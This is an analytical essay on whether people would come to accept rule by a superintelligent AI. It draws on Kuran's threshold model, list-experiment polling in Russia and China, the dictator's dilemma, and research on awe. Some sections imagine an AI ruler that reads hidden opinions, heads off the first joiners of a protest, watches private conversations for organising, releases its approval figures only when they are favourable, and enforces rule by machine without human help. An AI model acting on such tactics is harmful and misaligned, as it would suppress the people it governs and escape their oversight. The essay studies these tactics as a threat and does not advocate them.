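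Kuran's article *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the same theory to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. *COU 4*, a University of Rochester teaching page, explains the article's model with thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of other people who must join a protest before that person will join. Bold people have lower thresholds than cautious people. The table shows three towns of ten people each.

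| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in town A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Thresholds in town B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Thresholds in town C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In town A, person 1 goes out to protest alone. Persons 2 and 3 would each join if they saw two people protesting, but they see only one, so they stay home, as does everyone else. Town B is the same except that person 2 needs to see only one protester, and so joins person 1. Two protesters are enough for person 3 to join, then person 4 joins, and so on until all ten are protesting.

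The average threshold is 4.6 in town A and 4.5 in town B. Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey would show almost no difference between the two towns, yet only one person protests in town A while the whole population protests in town B. Town C has an average threshold of only 1.8. Its people are much more willing to protest than those in town B, perhaps because they are angrier, but only one person does because nobody is willing to be second.

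Kuran developed an idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that a crowd's behavior depends on how people's choices interact as well as on their motives. Observers who see ten people in the street would be wrong to infer that all ten felt the same way. Person 10 in town B might prefer the government and join only because staying home has become dangerous. Kuran notes that many of the Shah's supporters switched to Khomeini's side as the Shah's defeat became likely. A revolution can therefore reveal hidden opinions and give other people a reason to start hiding theirs.

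The threshold model implies that forecasters can't tell from a population's quiet alone whether people accept AI rule or secretly oppose it. All three towns could be equally quiet the day before person 1 goes out, but a quiet town might also be full of people with no wish to protest, however many others did.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

In 1978 the Czech playwright Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the workers of the world. He displays the sign because everyone does and because he could get into trouble if he refused. His neighbors display theirs for the same reasons, and together they make the government look popular.

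Eleven years later, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell within months. In Leipzig, a small congregation had met every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, around 1,200 people gathered there on September 4, 1989, with banners calling for a free country, and agents of the Stasi, the secret police, tore them down. By October 2, up to 20,000 people were marching around the city's ring road, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 2, 1989*.

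October 9 was the most dangerous day. The authorities expected violence and had prepared for it, but the 70,000 demonstrators stayed peaceful, and local leaders chose not to attack them. In a witness's account, *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, Schneider (1990) describes the crowd as "fearful yet unyielding". A week later 120,000 people marched, and on October 23 at least 250,000 did. The Berlin Wall opened on November 9.

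This looks very much like town B. Each march showed people who wanted change that others wanted it too, and each one that ended without bloodshed made the next seem safer. In early 1990, at Kuran's request, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling firm, asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

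Other scholars explain the growth of the crowds differently. Susanne Lohmann, who analyzed 42 of the Monday demonstrations in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), argues that turnout revealed how bad the regime was, and that the marches died down once everyone knew. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp objected that her model lacked data on what protesters thought. He argues that surveys from 1990 suggest protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. That would also be a problem for Kuran's model, which assumes that people ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is so small.

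The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks the crowds get too much credit and that the communist establishment brought down its own system everywhere except Poland. A review in The New York Review of Books calls this argument "stridently revisionist". His explanation is partly compatible with the cascade. Soviet tanks had crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was unwilling to send them again. If people suspected this, many of their thresholds would have fallen, and the cascade would have begun because they feared their governments' threats less.

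A weakness of Kuran's theory is that nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, so almost any uprising, or the absence of one, will fit it afterwards. Its more useful claim is that many people hide their opinions, and researchers have found a way to test that.

### Measuring what people hide

A list experiment lets people admit to an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Researchers randomly divide a sample into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, three politicians, and the other sees the same list with a fourth name added. Each person says how many of the politicians they support, but not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people who support the fourth politician.

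The best-known use of the method is Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), *Is Putin's popularity real?*, which measured support for Vladimir Putin in early 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea. In the January survey, Russians shown the names of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while those also shown Putin's name supported 1.92. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81% supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did. Chance could easily explain the five-point gap, so Putin's popularity seemed to be mostly real.

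The team repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022, as the state became more repressive. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports list estimates of his support that were often about 20 points below the direct answers. This gap alone doesn't show that a fifth of Russians were lying about Putin, because the list method itself could lower the estimates. As a placebo, the researchers had also run lists with Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, whom Russians have no obvious reason to lie about.

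| Date | Added name | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% |

Support for Castro dropped too, and support for Leonid Brezhnev, a long-dead Soviet leader, dropped by 22 points in June 2021. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, whoever is on it. The researchers call this artificial deflation, and it could account for most or all of Putin's gap. For the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, however, the lists gave roughly the same figures as direct questions, even though he was in prison and people had reason to hide their support for him. If deflation lowered his estimates as well, his real support was higher than people admitted.

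Frye and colleagues tentatively conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly nine or ten points, so the method would miss a modest amount of lying.

Evidence from China suggests more concealment. In two online surveys in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each, around 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, while list experiments put the figure between 65% and 70%. More than 85% agreed when asked directly that China's system of government is the best for the country, compared with just over 50% in the list experiments. The share who reported that fear of repression kept them from protesting was 8% when asked directly and nearly 40% in the list experiments.

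Earlier studies found smaller gaps. In a face-to-face survey from 2012–13, which Nicholson and Huang discuss in *Making the List*, only 4 percentage points more people expressed distrust of the central government in a list experiment than when asked directly. Across authoritarian countries, people overstate their support for the regime by an average of 14 points, according to Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor's *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (2020). The Chinese estimates from 2020 could be too low if people undercounted, as Russians did with Castro, or too high if people who fear online surveillance didn't trust the list either.

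Even by the lowest of these figures, about half the population supports the Communist Party. Fear hides a good deal of opposition in China, but the population does not seem to be united against its rulers. An AI ruler with the Party's record might also have tens of millions of sincere supporters, alongside many people who only pretend to support it. The lists cannot show why the sincere ones support the government, or whether they would still do so without its threats and benefits.

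False support can also produce real support. In experiments within four Russian surveys, information that made Putin seem more or less popular changed how many people supported him, and list experiments indicated that the change was genuine. People may take a leader's popularity as evidence that he governs well, or they may just like to agree with their neighbors. Havel's greengrocer might then help the government more than he realized, because his sign could persuade a passer-by who doesn't know it is insincere.

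People can also misjudge their neighbors in the other direction, by thinking them less tolerant of dissent than they are. In an experiment reported in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, participants rated themselves as more tolerant of opposition to a law than they thought other people were. If most people make that mistake, they will expect more disapproval for speaking up than they would face. Some people under a feared ruler may therefore stay silent because they fear neighbors who are silent for the same reason.

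### The dictator's dilemma

Preference falsification also causes trouble for the ruler, which Ronald Wintrobe, a Canadian economist, called the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a dictator, the less willing they are to tell him that they dislike him or his policies. He hears praise from everyone and cannot tell who means it, so greater repression leaves him less sure of his support and his safety.

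On December 21, 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator of Romania, held a mass rally in Bucharest to show that the people supported him, and state television broadcast it live. Such crowds had cheered on cue for years, but this one began to boo. He fled by helicopter the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day.

Dictators have tried various ways around the problem. The government of communist Czechoslovakia ran opinion polls but kept the results secret. *Now out of Never* records that every issue of its polling bulletin carried a notice to researchers that it was "not meant for the public", not even for their friends. This makes sense in Kuran's model, because a government wants to know how many opponents it has without letting them find out. China Leadership Monitor finds it sometimes surprising that the Chinese Communist Party has let academics study political attitudes since the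 1980s. The Party may allow this because it learns from the results.

Wintrobe's solution was for the dictator to buy loyalty by paying key supporters more than they could earn under anyone else. This gives them good reason to keep him in power, but also to exaggerate their affection. A dictator can also hold partly free elections. According to *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2025), by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach and colleagues, these can reveal discontent in a controlled way, but they also strengthen the opposition.

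The dilemma gives human dictators some reason to rule less harshly, because they learn more when people are less afraid. A superintelligence might not face this dilemma.

### A ruler that could see hidden opinions

Computers could infer some political views well before modern AI. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that a simple statistical model could use people's Facebook likes to tell Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. Those users were not trying to hide anything, and a frightened population would be more careful. But a superintelligence would have far more data than likes, such as years of conversations, purchases, hesitations and facial expressions, and would be much better at interpreting it. People who were careful about what they said might still reveal their opinions in other ways.

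An AI that knew its subjects' thresholds would rarely need mass repression. In town B it would only have to deal with person 2. It could arrest him, fix whatever had upset him, or delay the message telling him that person 1 was already outside. Human censors have used a crude version of this strategy. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported in 2013 that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together in the streets, even when the posts supported the government.

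The threshold model also shows how hard the task is. An AI that estimated person 2's threshold at 2 instead of 1 would expect one protester and get ten. Some people may also not know what they would do until they see a crowd, and then the AI has no settled opinion to discover. The AI could allow for such errors by keeping several of the boldest people content or away from protests, which would take little effort.

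Better information would make punishment more reliable too. The AI could raise q, the chance of catching someone who disobeys, to nearly 1, and lower r, the chance of punishing someone who obeys, to nearly 0. A penalty of 4 points, perhaps a month's loss of some privilege, would then be enough to stop Gwen from printing leaflets. The AI could end the executions and keep the same control. A visitor might see a relaxed, lightly governed society and could easily mistake this for acceptance. The residents might make the same mistake, since few people feel terrorized by a small penalty they know how to avoid.

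Once the AI knew what its subjects thought, it would no longer face Wintrobe's dilemma. Its subjects would each know that the AI could probably see what they thought, but they would still have no idea what their neighbors thought. The AI could keep them from finding out by watching private conversations for signs of organization. It could also publish accurate figures on its own support when they were high and withhold them when they were low. People would have no way to check the published figures or discover the withheld ones.

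Such abilities would make a calm population a less reliable sign of acceptance. Under human dictators, a long calm is at least weak evidence that many people accept the government, because hidden opposition sometimes breaks out. Under a superintelligence, decades without protests might just mean that it was good at preventing them.

### A ruler that needed nobody

Human rulers depend on the people they rule, as the French law student Étienne de La Boétie argued around 1550 in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he wrote, and the other eyes that spy on his subjects and hands that strike them belong to the subjects. If they stopped serving him, without attacking him, he would fall "like a great Colossus whose pedestal has been pulled away".

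La Boétie also explained why people usually go on serving a tyrant. Five or six people are close to him and profit from his rule, several hundred profit under them, and several thousand under those, until a large part of the country would lose something if he fell. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* uses his idea that rulers depend on obedience to explain the revolution of 1989. East Germans withdrew their cooperation by marching and by leaving for the West in huge numbers, and the state could not last without their obedience or labor.

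Two centuries after La Boétie, the Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that because the governed always outnumber the governors, rulers have only opinion to support them, in the most despotic governments as well as the freest. A sultan might force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he still has to lead his soldiers through their opinions. Kuran's model builds on this observation, which he credits to Hume.

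Hume's point about soldiers has held up well. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. Young's dissertation, *The Psychology of Repression and Dissent in Autocracy*, makes the same danger part of its explanation of repression. The forces a ruler builds to coerce citizens can also depose the ruler or demand a larger share of the money.

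Colossus begins in this position. It can fire missiles without human help, but it has no hands, so people carry out its executions. If the guards and engineers all refused at once, it could punish them only by destroying the society it meant to run. Forbin's colleagues have some power over it as long as it needs them.

A more advanced AI might not need human help. Robots and drones could watch people and enforce its orders, and other machines could grow food, repair power lines and build more machines. A general strike would then hurt the strikers without reducing the AI's output. A march of seventy thousand people would matter only if the AI cared about them, because there would be no frightened police commander who might refuse to shoot.

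Oil states are a mild example of what can happen when rulers depend less on their citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic, partly because rulers with oil money can tax people less and spend more on patronage and security. But even those rulers need soldiers, and most still spend heavily on keeping their citizens content. An AI with an automated army and economy would not need human soldiers or contented citizens.

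A superintelligence might still have a version of Hume's problem if it governed through other AIs. If it delegated policing to thousands of separate systems, it would have to be sure that they shared its goals and would not unite against it. Exact copies of itself might be more dependable than any human guard, but copies that learned from different experiences could start to disagree. Humans might gain from such a split, though the superintelligence's rule would depend on the opinions of the AIs enforcing it rather than on theirs.

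This affects the forecast that people will come to accept AI rule, because the evidence on approval of autocrats comes from human rulers who worked hard to win it. They used food, parades and propaganda because rulers who lose too much support risk losing power. A superintelligence that needed no cooperation would not face that pressure. It might still seek acceptance, because it wanted people to be happy or because willing subjects are less trouble, but it could also ignore their opinions for centuries without risk.

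The change would probably come gradually. In its early years the AI would need pharmacists. If Gwen and her colleagues resented it enough to work slowly or walk out, patients would die and its plans would be set back, so it would have a practical reason to find out what they wanted. Once machines ran the hospital, the AI would no longer depend on their work, and it might not punish Gwen even if she hated it openly.

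## Awe and deference to a superior intelligence

Even after an AI stopped threatening people, they might still not resist it if they felt too inferior to question what it did. Colossus expects something like this when it predicts that people will regard it with respect and awe as well as love. Pynadath doubted that people would love Colossus but found the awe believable.

### What awe is

Psychologists mostly follow the definition of awe that Keltner and Haidt (2003) proposed in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion*, drawing on writing from religion, philosophy, sociology and psychology. They argue that every clear case of awe has two parts. The person perceives something vast, and they have to change their existing understanding because it doesn't fit, which Keltner and Haidt call a need for accommodation. Perceptions of threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue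 and the supernatural give different experiences of awe their particular flavor.

A superintelligence could be vast in ability without being physically large. Suppose Gwen Tully, the pharmacist, asks the AI why her father's drug works. She understands the first page of the answer, but the next four thousand depend on chemistry no human has thought of. She has to revise her idea of what her own profession knows. Since this AI also executes saboteurs, her awe would probably include some sense of threat.

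Awe is easy to confuse with other responses to a powerful ruler, which have different causes and would fade for different reasons.

| Response | What the person believes or feels | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | The ruler may hurt me | The danger passes |
| Respect | The ruler deserves high regard | It behaves badly |
| Trust in expertise | The ruler is usually right about this subject | It makes mistakes |
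| Awe | The ruler is beyond anything I can take in | I understand it better or get used to it |
| Worship | The ruler is sacred, and I owe it devotion | I lose my faith |

Worship is also a practice, so people can perform it without feeling anything, as some of the Sect's members in Jones's sequel presumably do.

*Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020), an essay on AI in science fiction, uses an example from the Christian writer C. S. Lewis to distinguish awe from fear. Someone told that there is a tiger in the next room feels in danger, while someone who is told that there is "a mighty spirit in the room", and believes it, feels wonder and a sense of inadequacy. Lewis warned that such a being need not be good, and that a person overwhelmed by awe may come to think it "beyond good and evil". This could make awe more useful to a ruler than respect. If the AI executed an innocent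 man, people who respected it might change their minds about it, while those in awe of it might doubt that they were fit to judge.

### Leaders, tornadoes and awe

Keltner and Haidt also suggested that awe began as the response of low-ranking members of a group to a powerful leader, and that people later came to feel it toward mountains, music and gods. A group whose members revere their leader spends less effort fighting over rank, so awe could have helped such groups survive. If this is right, a superintelligence might trigger an ancient tendency to submit, and more strongly than any human leader.

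A review of awe research from the John Templeton Foundation (2018) describes a rival theory by Alice Chirico and David Yaden, who propose that awe helped people find safe shelter in places with wide views, where they could see predators coming. On that theory, awe has no special connection with obedience. Nobody has found a way to decide between the two theories.

Modern accounts of awe give the leader theory only modest support. In his book *Awe* (2023), Keltner describes 2,600 personal accounts that he and his colleagues collected in 26 countries. The most common source of awe was other people's courage, kindness or strength in hardship. Nobody mentioned a laptop or a smartphone. The accounts predate ChatGPT, but they suggest that an AI would inspire more awe by behaving admirably than by being technically impressive.

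Colossus introduces itself to the world with nuclear explosions, which might inspire a darker kind of awe. Gordon, Stellar and colleagues studied this kind in *The dark side of the sublime* (2017), using threats such as tornadoes and terrorist attacks. People who felt threat-based awe were more afraid and less certain than people who felt other kinds. Fradera (2017) describes one of the experiments, in which 603 people watched different videos. A video of tornadoes left viewers with lower wellbeing than either a pleasant awe-inspiring video or a neutral one. Feeling powerless seemed to explain part of the difference.

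Other researchers think this makes threat-based awe sound too much like fear. *The Curious Case of Threat-Awe* (Chaudhury, Garg and Jiang, 2022) argues that it is a mixed emotion, and *Awe and the Experience of the Sublime* (Arcangeli, Sperduti and colleagues, 2020) describes awe in general as a blend of pleasant feelings and fear. So people could marvel at Colossus and dread it at the same time. That would still be far from welcoming it, since people can also be fascinated by a tornado that they want to go away.

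### The small self

The best-supported effect of awe is that people feel smaller. For a 2017 study, Yang Bai and colleagues asked more than 1,100 travelers to draw themselves. Those at an overlook in Yosemite National Park drew themselves smaller than those at Fisherman's Wharf, a busy tourist spot in San Francisco. The researchers could not assign people to either place, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

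In one experiment in *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior* (2015), Paul Piff and colleagues randomly assigned ninety students to spend a minute looking up at either a grove of very tall eucalyptus trees or a nearby building. An experimenter then dropped a box of pens, apparently by accident. The students who had looked at the trees picked up more pens and also reported feeling less entitled.

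People who help a stranger pick up pens after feeling awe would not necessarily obey a ruler, and awe may make them harder to persuade. Vladas Griskevicius, Michelle Shiota and Samantha Neufeld reported in 2010 that several pleasant emotions, including amusement, made people easier to persuade with weak arguments, while awe made them harder to persuade. If awe forces people to revise their understanding, it may also make them pay closer attention to what they hear. An awestruck population might then examine an AI's justifications more carefully than a cheerful population would.

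Awe of a human leader may instead make people hold back their emotions. Jochen Menges and colleagues found in *The awestruck effect* (2015) that followers of charismatic leaders tended to do this, although theories of charisma predict that followers will express their emotions. A crowd that falls silent before a leader is at least showing deference, but it may also be hiding disagreement, so awe could add to the preference falsification that fear produces.

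None of these experiments involved a ruler, and their effects lasted minutes. The results support the prediction that people would feel small beside a superintelligence, but they do not show that people who feel small want to obey.

### Pride

Feeling inferior to a machine might hurt less than feeling inferior to a person. Colossus claims that people will lose only their pride, and will mind losing it to a machine less than losing it to other humans. David Hume similarly observed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a common soldier envies his sergeant or corporal more than his general, because people compare themselves with those close to them.

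Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni tested something close to the claim in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019). When people thought about workers in general losing their jobs, most preferred that other humans replace them. When they imagined losing their own job, more of them preferred a robot. Being replaced by a robot threatened their self-worth less, because they did not compare themselves with it in the same way. But they also thought a robot would be worse for their economic future.

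This is the best evidence for any of Colossus's claims about feeling, but it concerns a single imagined job loss, and some people do take defeat by a machine personally. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost a match to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he said that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat.

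### Thoughts of God and acceptance of AI

Religious people already believe in an intelligence far above their own, so they might find it easier to defer to a machine. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants. When participants thought about God before choosing between human and AI recommendations, they relied less on the humans and were more willing to consider the AI's advice on matters such as food, mutual funds and dental procedures.

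Karataş and Cutright explained this by saying that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans in general make mistakes. They also tested whether God and AI seem alike because both are mysterious, and found no support for that. So even in the original results, participants had lost some confidence in people and were not treating the AI as godlike.

The finding then failed to replicate. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five experiments that had run online. The replication database FORRT records correlations between 0.00 and 0.03 for the first four. Even at 0.03, thinking about God accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers.

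In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright suggested that the effect might depend on how well participants had followed the instructions to think about God and on what they already thought of AI. Either could matter, especially since opinions of AI were changing quickly at the time. But an effect that disappears when those opinions shift would be of little use in forecasting how people will feel about a superintelligence. Moore and colleagues did not retry the other three experiments, and they could not say why the five they did retry had failed.

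The original paper also linked religion to the use of automated financial advisers in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries. Countries differ in many other ways, so these data cannot make up for the weakness of the experiments. Reminders of God have also failed to produce an expected effect in other research. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two replications, with 1,104 participants in all, that tested whether such reminders make people take more risks. Neither supported the claim, although nine earlier studies had.

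*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025. Those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were moderate (0.31 and 0.33) and held after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and politics.

Awe of AI seems to explain little of why religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more often. The main reason was that they ask everyone for moral advice more often, including friends and family. In the researchers' statistical models, this habit accounted for roughly 70% of the link between being religious and asking chatbots in the first study, and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over 20% in each. A general belief in deferring to authority made no clear difference once the models included the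 other explanations. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so they may also have come to see chatbots as authorities because they were already using them.

### Obeying a robot and taking an AI's advice

People may obey a machine without being in awe of it. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a man in another room stronger and stronger electric shocks. The shocks were fake. In the best-known version of the experiment, 65% of the volunteers continued to the highest setting, 450 volts. Uzelac and Yang describe in *Obedience to Authority* how the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann inspired the experiments.

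In *Obedience to robot* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński repeated a milder version of Milgram's obedience experiment in Poland. Ethical limits now allow only ten shock buttons and a maximum of 150 volts, according to the news service Science in Poland. A humanoid robot gave the orders to twenty people, and a professor gave them to another twenty. Obedience was very high in both groups, and the researchers found no difference between them.

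With only twenty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 20 percentage points. A larger problem is that the Polish volunteers may have been deferring to the university without thinking the robot wise. They had agreed to take part in research, and the robot was speaking for the researchers. When Milgram had an apparently ordinary man give the orders instead of a scientist, only 20% of participants went on to the highest shock.

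In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, however, 63% of people doing a tedious task obeyed a humanoid robot supervisor, compared with 75% who obeyed a human one (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025). People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. Neither robot was visibly superior to the participants, so these studies are evidence about machines in official roles. They don't show how people would respond to a machine that was plainly much cleverer than they were.

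Advice is closer to what a superintelligence would offer. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave each of 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Participants' judgments shifted toward the advice they received, though most said they would have reached the same judgment without it. People who think they are making up their own minds are not in awe of their adviser, which may make them easier to lead.

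In three experiments on AI judgments of moral wrongdoing, however, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that people's reactions depended about as much on whether the verdict suited their existing moral and political values as on how they felt about AI. If people deferred to an AI because they thought it understood far more than they did, they should accept even verdicts they disliked. Today's participants had no reason to think that, and someone who had watched an AI cure dementia might give more weight to its view of a moral question. Still, these results suggest that people would resist verdicts that offend their deepest values, which is the case that matters for AI rule.

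### People who treat AI as divine

A few people have moved from deference to worship. In 2017 the engineer Anthony Levandowski set up Way of the Future, which Hipple describes as the first church for worshipping robot overlords. Levandowski told *Wired* that he wanted control of the planet to pass peacefully from humans to something smarter. The church attracted far more journalists than worshippers, and he closed it a few years later, before it had held regular services. In 2023 he announced that he was reviving it.

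Millions of people have since used chatbots that present themselves as spiritual guides or even as deities, according to Zheng and colleagues. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI Jesus on a screen in its confessional for two months. About two-thirds of the visitors who gave feedback said they had had a spiritual experience. Most visitors presumably directed any devotion at Jesus and treated the software as a way to reach him, as they might treat an icon.

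In other cases the user decides that the chatbot is holy. Miles Klee's *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, published in *Rolling Stone* in May 2025, includes an account from a woman whose partner had begun to trust ChatGPT over her. He told her that it was teaching him to talk to God, then sometimes said that it was God, and finally said that he himself was God. The bot had given him mystical names and praised everything he wrote as groundbreaking.

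This is almost the opposite of awe as Keltner and Haidt define it, because the man felt larger and the chatbot won him over with flattery. Some people in such stories were probably ill already, and nobody knows how many cases there are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is more than half a million people, but most of them may not have religious ideas about the software. Still, the cases suggest that an AI seeking devotion might do better by making its followers feel chosen than by making them feel small.

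Most believers and their churches resist the idea of a sacred machine. The website Catholic.com introduced an AI "priest" in 2024 and removed its clerical title within two days after complaints. Zheng and colleagues also cite research in which robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment. AI may compete with religion more than it attracts religious devotion. In an experiment with 1,400 people, *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* found that reading about advances in AI lowered religious conviction more than reading about other scientific advances did. People can come to rely on a machine for help they once prayed for without worshipping it.

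People have worshipped living rulers, and a superintelligence would have a better claim to godlike powers than any of them. The Athenians gave divine honors to the Macedonian general Demetrius after he freed their city in 307 BC, but shut him out of it after he lost a great battle in 301. Some years later they greeted him with a hymn, singing that other gods were far away, or had no ears, or did not exist, while he was present and could bring them peace. In 287 they revolted against him. Their worship closely tracked his power and usefulness, so it was closer to self-interest than to attachment.

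### The Aztecs and the Spaniards

Science fiction often assumes that people will worship whatever has overwhelming power. Hipple finds this in episode after episode of *Star Trek*, where villagers revere a computer until Captain Kirk destroys it. He finds Colossus's prediction that people will come to love it "alarmingly believable" and concludes that human groups tend to submit to overwhelming power. But his examples are fiction, so they show only what scriptwriters and their audiences found plausible.

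The most famous supposed case from history is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. In the familiar story, the Aztecs took Hernán Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, who had promised to return from the east, and were too awed to defend themselves when he landed in 1519. The historian Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that there is little evidence they ever seriously believed Cortés was the god.

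Cortés wrote long letters during the conquest and never claimed that anyone took him for a god. His former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to Mexico, was one of the first to make that claim in print, in 1552. The full story of Quetzalcoatl's return appears only in the 1560s, in a history that a Spanish friar compiled with Indigenous students. Many of the students came from the families of Aztec priests and nobles. Their elders had failed to foresee the invasion, and a prophecy made the defeat easier to excuse.

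The Aztecs did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". But the word could also mean a dangerous spirit or a person impersonating a deity in a ceremony. As a joke, Cortés once sent an old, lame, one-eyed musketeer to frighten the Aztecs' local forces, on the theory that he would pass for a *teotl*. The joke makes sense only if the word suggested a weird sorcerer more than a glorious god. According to one friar, people in the first villages the Spaniards reached thought a horse and its rider were a single creature but corrected the mistake within days.

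The Aztecs' actions are better evidence of what they believed than later accounts by others. Their emperor, Moctezuma, had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats. During the war that followed, Aztec warriors made extra-long spears to use against horsemen and steered their canoes in zigzags to spoil the gunners' aim. They captured a cannon, realized they could not use it, and sank it in a lake. The Aztecs also remembered the Spaniards jabbing their fingers in one another's faces after a Spanish catapult threw its stone almost straight up.

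The Aztecs still understood that they were outmatched. Their accounts of the war dwell on iron, guns and crossbows, and in them Moctezuma tells his people, "we are not their match". Some neighboring towns joined Cortés after he burned villages that resisted him. So people recognized the Spaniards' large technical advantage, and many complied out of fear and self-interest, without worshipping them. In the first years after the conquest, Cortés ordered Aztec nobles to send their sons to the friars' school, but they sent servants instead.

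Townsend is correcting an old exaggeration, but religion may still have shaped how the Aztecs saw the invaders. Davíd Carrasco, reviewing her later work, stresses that the Aztecs' gods were present throughout their daily lives. But people can interpret strangers in religious terms and still fight them. On the Pacific island of Tanna, followers of a figure called John Frum came to expect American goods and marched like American soldiers, but their movement began around 1940 as a rejection of the missionaries and colonial officials who held power over them.

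The gap between people and a superintelligence would be far wider than the one between Aztecs and Spaniards. The Aztecs could see Cortés's men eat, bleed and quarrel, and could work out what a crossbow did by watching one. A superintelligence might show no weaknesses and have weapons that people could not understand. The Mexican case therefore doesn't rule out that people would worship a superintelligence, but it removes the best-known historical reason to expect it. It also shows that both a conqueror's admirers and the descendants of the conquered can exaggerate the awe that people felt at the time.

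### Whether awe survives familiarity

On Keltner and Haidt's definition, awe depends on a mismatch between an experience and a person's understanding, so it should fade as that understanding adjusts. This seems to happen fast with AI. ChatGPT amazed people when it appeared in late 2022, and by early 2026 it had 900 million weekly users, many of whom asked it about hiring, investments and dating.

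Go players have lived with a superior intelligence since 2016, though it is superior only at Go. During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the program placed a stone where no professional would have put it. Fan Hui, a champion who was watching, said it was not a human move and called it "so beautiful". Professionals now train with stronger programs every day and copy their openings. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that human play improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived.

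Chess players still defer to programs that no longer amaze them. When a program and a grandmaster disagree about a move, hardly anyone sides with the grandmaster. This is trust in expertise, and it grows with each correct answer. The programs have no power over the players, who can switch them off, so the example shows only that people can defer to a superior mind for years without revering it.

Awe can last when people try to renew it. In a 2020 study by Virginia Sturm and colleagues, 52 older adults took a short walk every week for eight weeks. The researchers asked half of them to visit new places and look at them with fresh eyes, and this group reported more awe as the weeks went by. Religions renew awe through festivals, music and tall buildings. An AI ruler could stage its own displays, and its supporters might also organize some for free.

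A superintelligent AI could also inspire awe by keeping its distance. The English journalist Walter Bagehot wrote of the British monarchy in 1867 that "we must not let in daylight upon magic". Colossus, sealed inside a mountain, is easier to revere than an assistant that helps people with household chores. But Colossus also promises to solve everyone's problems, and an AI that did so would be in constant contact with its subjects, so it might have to choose between helping them and staying mysterious.

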